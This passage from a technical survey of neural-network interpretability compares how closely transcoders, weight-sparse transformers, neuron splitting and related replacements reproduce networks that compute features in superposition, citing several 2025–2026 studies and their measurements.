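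A third active feature adds noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. Newgas estimates that the variance of a reading is proportional to s²/d, for s active features and d neurons, and argues that this beats the sparse construction if s grows more slowly than √d/log²m, where m is the total number of features. But for 1,000 neurons and 100 features, √d/log²m is about 1.5, and the networks had three active features, so the argument doesn't explain the main experiment. At this size, the theoretical construction would also connect each neuron to about two thirds of the features, so it would hardly be sparse. Newgas's other explanation, that training included weight decay, seems more convincing here. Weight decay penalises large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons.

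Newgas also trained a network with 4,950 neurons, enough to compute every AND perfectly with one neuron each. Training still produced the noisy solution in which ANDs share neurons. Extra width evidently doesn't make a network monosemantic if nothing in training favors that.

An exact equivalent of the network with 1,000 neurons would be very large. With the typical weights above and the bias of 0.05 that Newgas uses as an example, a neuron's AND-expansion has a term for every triple of features in which at least two have negative weights. That is about 16% of all triples for each neuron, so across 1,000 neurons practically every one of the 161,700 triples needs its own unit. If at most three features can be active at once, the equivalent is as large as the lookup table described earlier.

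### Reading a formula from the weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* looks for a more orderly kind of sharing in small networks trained on boolean formulas such as (x₃ AND x₆) OR (x₂ AND x₄). Adler, Alistarh and Shavit sorted the networks' weights into positive, negative and zero. A network that computes x₃ AND x₆ in the way they expect has a group of neurons with positive weights on both inputs and a negative bias. This group plays the same role as an output channel in Adler and Shavit's construction. For several networks with one hidden layer, the paper recovers the whole formula from these patterns, without running the network or training a second one.

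However, the recovered formula is the clean circuit, which the network may not compute exactly. The signs of the weights leave out their sizes, which determine how a neuron responds when unrelated inputs are active. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained eight neurons on a formula with eight clauses, each an AND of four inputs. Only four of the clauses had clear codes in the weights, and the network was right on 78.7% of test inputs, so it disagreed with the formula it was trained on for about 21% of them.

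For deeper networks, Adler and his coauthors propose writing each layer's weights as a product of two matrices. One decodes the previous layer into a single value per feature, and the other encodes those values with new codes. This resembles the lifted network without the nonlinearities. Their tests are preliminary and cover networks with one hidden layer and either an added embedding layer or several outputs.

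### A trained code that three numbers nearly describe

In the opening section's task of computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, the low loss under squared error depended on a mixture of features in the target, so it probably wasn't a sign of computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) continued training such a network without the mixture, and its loss immediately returned to 0.0833 per feature, the level of a network that computes only half the features. They didn't fully explain the original network, since the weights they built by hand from the mixture beat the 0.0833 baseline but not the trained network.

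Training on the fourth power of the error did produce a shared code. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found that every other exponent they tried above 2 also spread the error evenly over the features. They call the 5 to 7 neurons that a feature activates its codeword. In the fourth-power network, a feature's weights average 0.34 on its codeword and −0.02 on the other neurons. When they moved the activations that one feature produced onto another feature's codeword of the same length, the second feature's output was the largest in every case. The choice of neurons therefore identifies the feature, and the exact activations matter much less.

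This suggests that three numbers can describe the network: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and one number that scales the output. The output weights are then a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (the pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing them). The table compares the resulting networks with the trained one.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
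|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Trained codewords, each input weight fitted separately | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed codewords, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, three numbers | 1.90 |
| 50 features computed exactly, 50 ignored | about 28 |

The loss scales with the fourth power of the error, so a loss ratio of 1.13 means errors about 3% larger, and a ratio of 28 means errors about 2.3 times as large. The designed codewords have five neurons each and as little overlap as the researchers could arrange. They work as well as the trained ones, so it doesn't seem to matter which neurons are assigned to each feature.

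Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim couldn't fully account for the remaining difference. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which explains about 67% of the variation among the codeword weights. But the best-fitting weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to equally many codewords. The trained output weights also differ slightly from a pseudoinverse, for unclear reasons.

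The three-number network is not a wider replacement, because it still has 50 shared neurons. The ratios also compare each network with the ideal ReLU rather than the trained network, so a ratio of 1.00 wouldn't show that two networks compute the same function. The clean circuit, with 100 neurons, has a loss of 0 but isn't equivalent to the trained network, because the trained network's outputs are too small.

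The method for sparse real-valued inputs gives an exact replacement by copying each neuron once for every pair of features. This takes up to 247,500 copies, plus units that read single features, and many copies compare two features in a ratio of about 17 to 1. The replacement is guaranteed to be exact only when at most two features are active, as in about 68% of the training inputs.

### Transcoders and their error terms

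Researchers don't have a list of a language model's features to start from, so they train a replacement to find them. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer made of ordinary neurons, and a transcoder is a layer trained to predict an MLP's output while keeping few of its own units active. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

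Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two ways of using a transcoder, one of which is a full replacement that uses the transcoder's predictions in every layer. According to Knowledge Atlas, a site that summarizes interpretability research, the largest transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*, used this way, gives the same most likely next token as the original network on 50% of prompts. Even on those prompts, the probabilities of other tokens can differ, so the full replacement is far from exact.

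A local replacement corrects the transcoder's predictions for one prompt. The researchers run the original model on that prompt, subtract the predictions from the true MLP outputs, and add the differences back as fixed error terms. The replacement then matches the original model exactly on that prompt. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* notes that the match depends entirely on these terms, which contain what the learned features miss.

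The U-AND example shows why a local replacement is not an exact equivalent. On a French legal text with a date, the compressed network's reading for "French" and "legal text" was 1.25. A transcoder with a clean unit for this AND would output 1, so the error term is 0.25. Without the date, the original's reading is 1 and the error term should be 0, but the old term would raise the replacement's output to 1.25. Finding the right term for the new text requires running the original again. The admissible set of a local replacement is therefore a single prompt, and its error terms don't stand for any concept. The leftover matrix in parameter decomposition is less ad hoc, because it stays the same for every input. Local replacements also take their attention patterns from the original model, so they leave part of the computation unexplained even on that one prompt.

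A replacement that predicts a network's outputs more accurately would not necessarily show how the network works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a boolean model with a known circuit and found that they could match the model's behaviour while replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. An exact equivalent is allowed to do this, since only its outputs have to match, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which intermediate concepts the original network uses.

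### Transformers trained with few connections

Connections between transcoder features are also noisy, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that finding a readable circuit therefore requires a separate calculation for every prompt. At OpenAI, they instead trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

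For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as many units as they could while keeping the task loss below a target, and froze each removed unit at its average activation. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person might be able to trace what they do even without the task's data. A circuit for counting nested brackets is harder to isolate because its six main channels have 283 connections.

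These are new models, not replacements for the dense ones, and equal loss doesn't make them equivalent. There is some evidence that the two kinds of model work alike. The bracket circuit averages a signal over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. A shared mistake is better evidence of a common method than a shared correct answer, but this example concerns only one task and doesn't involve interference.

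Gao and colleagues linked a sparse model to a particular dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", pairs of maps that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. They also trained hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, to reproduce the dense model's predictions. Each hybrid switches models only once, though the layers could be combined in many more ways.

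They tested the bridges by changing one interpretable channel in a four-layer sparse model and translating the change into its dense partner. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that predicts a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These experiments show that some units correspond. They don't show how often the two models make the same prediction, so we don't know how far the match is from exact.

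The sparse models also have some units that did not respond to a single concept across the whole training distribution, especially in circuits for harder tasks, although other units did. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights instead of units. They removed one weight at a time, asked a language model to describe the contexts where its removal mattered, and checked the description on new text. A description passed if restoring the weight only in the described contexts undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

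| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no description that passes the test. Some of these weights may still serve a single concept, because the test can't reliably measure weights that have almost no effect on the loss, and the language model may have missed valid descriptions of others. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with larger effects passed.

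Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, which could make them impractical even if their width is bounded. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

Starting from a trained model and removing connections while training it further may take less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention. On two tasks with GPT-2, the most important attention heads before and after sparsification overlapped only partly. The paper treats this as an expected result of reorganizing the computation. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the partial overlap means that the sparse circuit can't be taken as a description of the old one.

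### Splitting the neurons of an existing network

Splitting neurons seems the most direct way to turn a shared network into a wider one. Kong and colleagues replace every neuron with several copies and divide its inputs among them without overlap. Each copy keeps the original bias and output weights. They then remove the smallest weights until the network has no more nonzero weights than the original, and train it further.

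A neuron might add up four boolean features, subtract 1, and help compute two ANDs, one of features 1 and 2 and the other of features 3 and 4. Splitting the neuron by AND gives one copy features 1 and 2 and the other copy features 3 and 4.

| Active features | Original neuron | Sum of the two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |

The copies keep both ANDs and remove the interference between them. This improves the network but also changes the function it computes, even before further training. If the split instead pairs feature 1 with feature 3 and feature 2 with feature 4, the sum for features 1 and 2 is 0, so further training has to restore the AND.

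In the experiment with eight clauses, doubling the number of neurons and splitting them by clause raised accuracy from 78.7% to 99.4%. Random splits reached 88.7%. Every test input has a yes-or-no answer, so the gain from splitting by clause means that the clause-split network and the dense one disagree on at least 20.7% of the inputs, which is evidence against their equivalence.

Kong and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each clause has to itself. In networks that started with eight neurons, the total for eight clauses rose from 3.9 to 7.0 with clause-based splits and to 6.8 with random ones, where 8 would mean no overlap. With 32 clauses, the total rose from 7.7 to only 16.9 and 13.8, respectively. Splitting therefore reduces sharing but doesn't eliminate it, and more sharing remains when features greatly outnumber neurons.

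Their theory predicts that doubling the width with random connections will cut the number of neurons shared by two given clauses by a factor of about 128. But each clause also needs at least one neuron that still reads all four of its inputs. By their formula, a network needs about 41 original neurons for a 95% chance that all eight clauses have such a neuron, and the network in the experiment had only eight original neurons. This probably helps explain why random splits did worse than clause-based ones.

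The effect also appears in image classification, but it shrinks as the original network gets wider. On one task with 100 classes, random splitting raised accuracy from 32.7% to 51.3% when the original network had four neurons, and from 79.2% to 79.3% when it had 128. Splits based on groups of related inputs did no better than random ones, which Kong and colleagues take as a sign that the groups missed the true features. They didn't test transformers. Splitting satisfies the limits on width and connections, but the resulting network isn't exactly equivalent to the original. Outside the boolean tasks, nobody knows whether the new neurons are any closer to single concepts.

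### What a remaining error could mean

When a replacement still differs from the original network, an exact equivalent of that size may exist that training did not find, an equivalent may require more units, or none may exist. The training objective can also prevent an exact match. Suppose a unit should output 1, and training minimizes its squared error plus 0.1 times its output, a penalty meant to keep activity sparse. The output that minimizes this sum is 0.95, even though the unit could output 1.

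Measuring the error at many widths would help separate these explanations, provided the rules for what a unit may compute stay the same. If the error is 0 on every admissible input once the replacement is wide enough, the earlier replacement was too narrow. If the error levels off above 0, either training failed to find a better solution or units of that type cannot match the network exactly. As shown earlier, single-feature units cannot match ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), since their error is at least ¼ on some input at any width.

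An error that falls steadily as the replacement gets wider doesn't show that an exact equivalent exists. Networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like if they are wide enough. Their error on ReLU(min(x₁, x₂) − ½) can therefore keep shrinking towards 0, even though an earlier section showed that no such network of finite width can match this function exactly.

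Existing measurements only partly show how closely wider replacements match trained networks. Newgas varied the width of networks trained on U-AND, but trained them on the clean task, not to imitate another network. Kong and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of neurons and measured accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that wider models with the same number of nonzero weights had lower loss and smaller circuits. They think the remaining polysemantic units might disappear if their models had millions of units per layer instead of thousands, but suggest that a little superposition might always be useful. Their results don't show which is right. For transcoders, agreement on half of all prompts is too far from a perfect match to indicate what a much wider transcoder would achieve.

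A better test would start from a network with a known exact equivalent, such as Adler and Shavit's. Researchers could train wider replacements to imitate it and check whether the error disappears once the replacements are wide enough for one unit per AND. If the error remains, the training is at fault. With 100 features and at most two active, there are only 5,051 inputs, so researchers could check every one. None of the studies above includes this test, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan a similar test of parameter decomposition, using their trained network as the known answer.

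Measurements on the original network can rule out particular kinds of equivalent, although no number of failed replacements can prove that none exists. Suppose every unit in the replacement reads at most two boolean features and the output is a weighted sum of the units. The replacement then has no three-way interactions, which are calculated by adding and subtracting a network's outputs on eight input patterns. If the original has a three-way interaction of size I, the replacement must be wrong by at least I/8 on at least one of those patterns. For a U-AND neuron with three features, I is 1, so the error is at least ⅛ however many two-feature units the replacement has.

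Zhang's group already measures interactions like these in trained networks, but between parts of the input, such as words, rather than internal features. Applying the bound to features would require switching them on and off independently, which is difficult without a reliable list of them. Interactions in an early layer might also never affect the output. Borobia and colleagues cite a study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports evidence of feature-specific error correction in large language models. If that correction removes interference completely, as thresholding does for boolean features, an exact equivalent could be much smaller than the interactions inside the network suggest.
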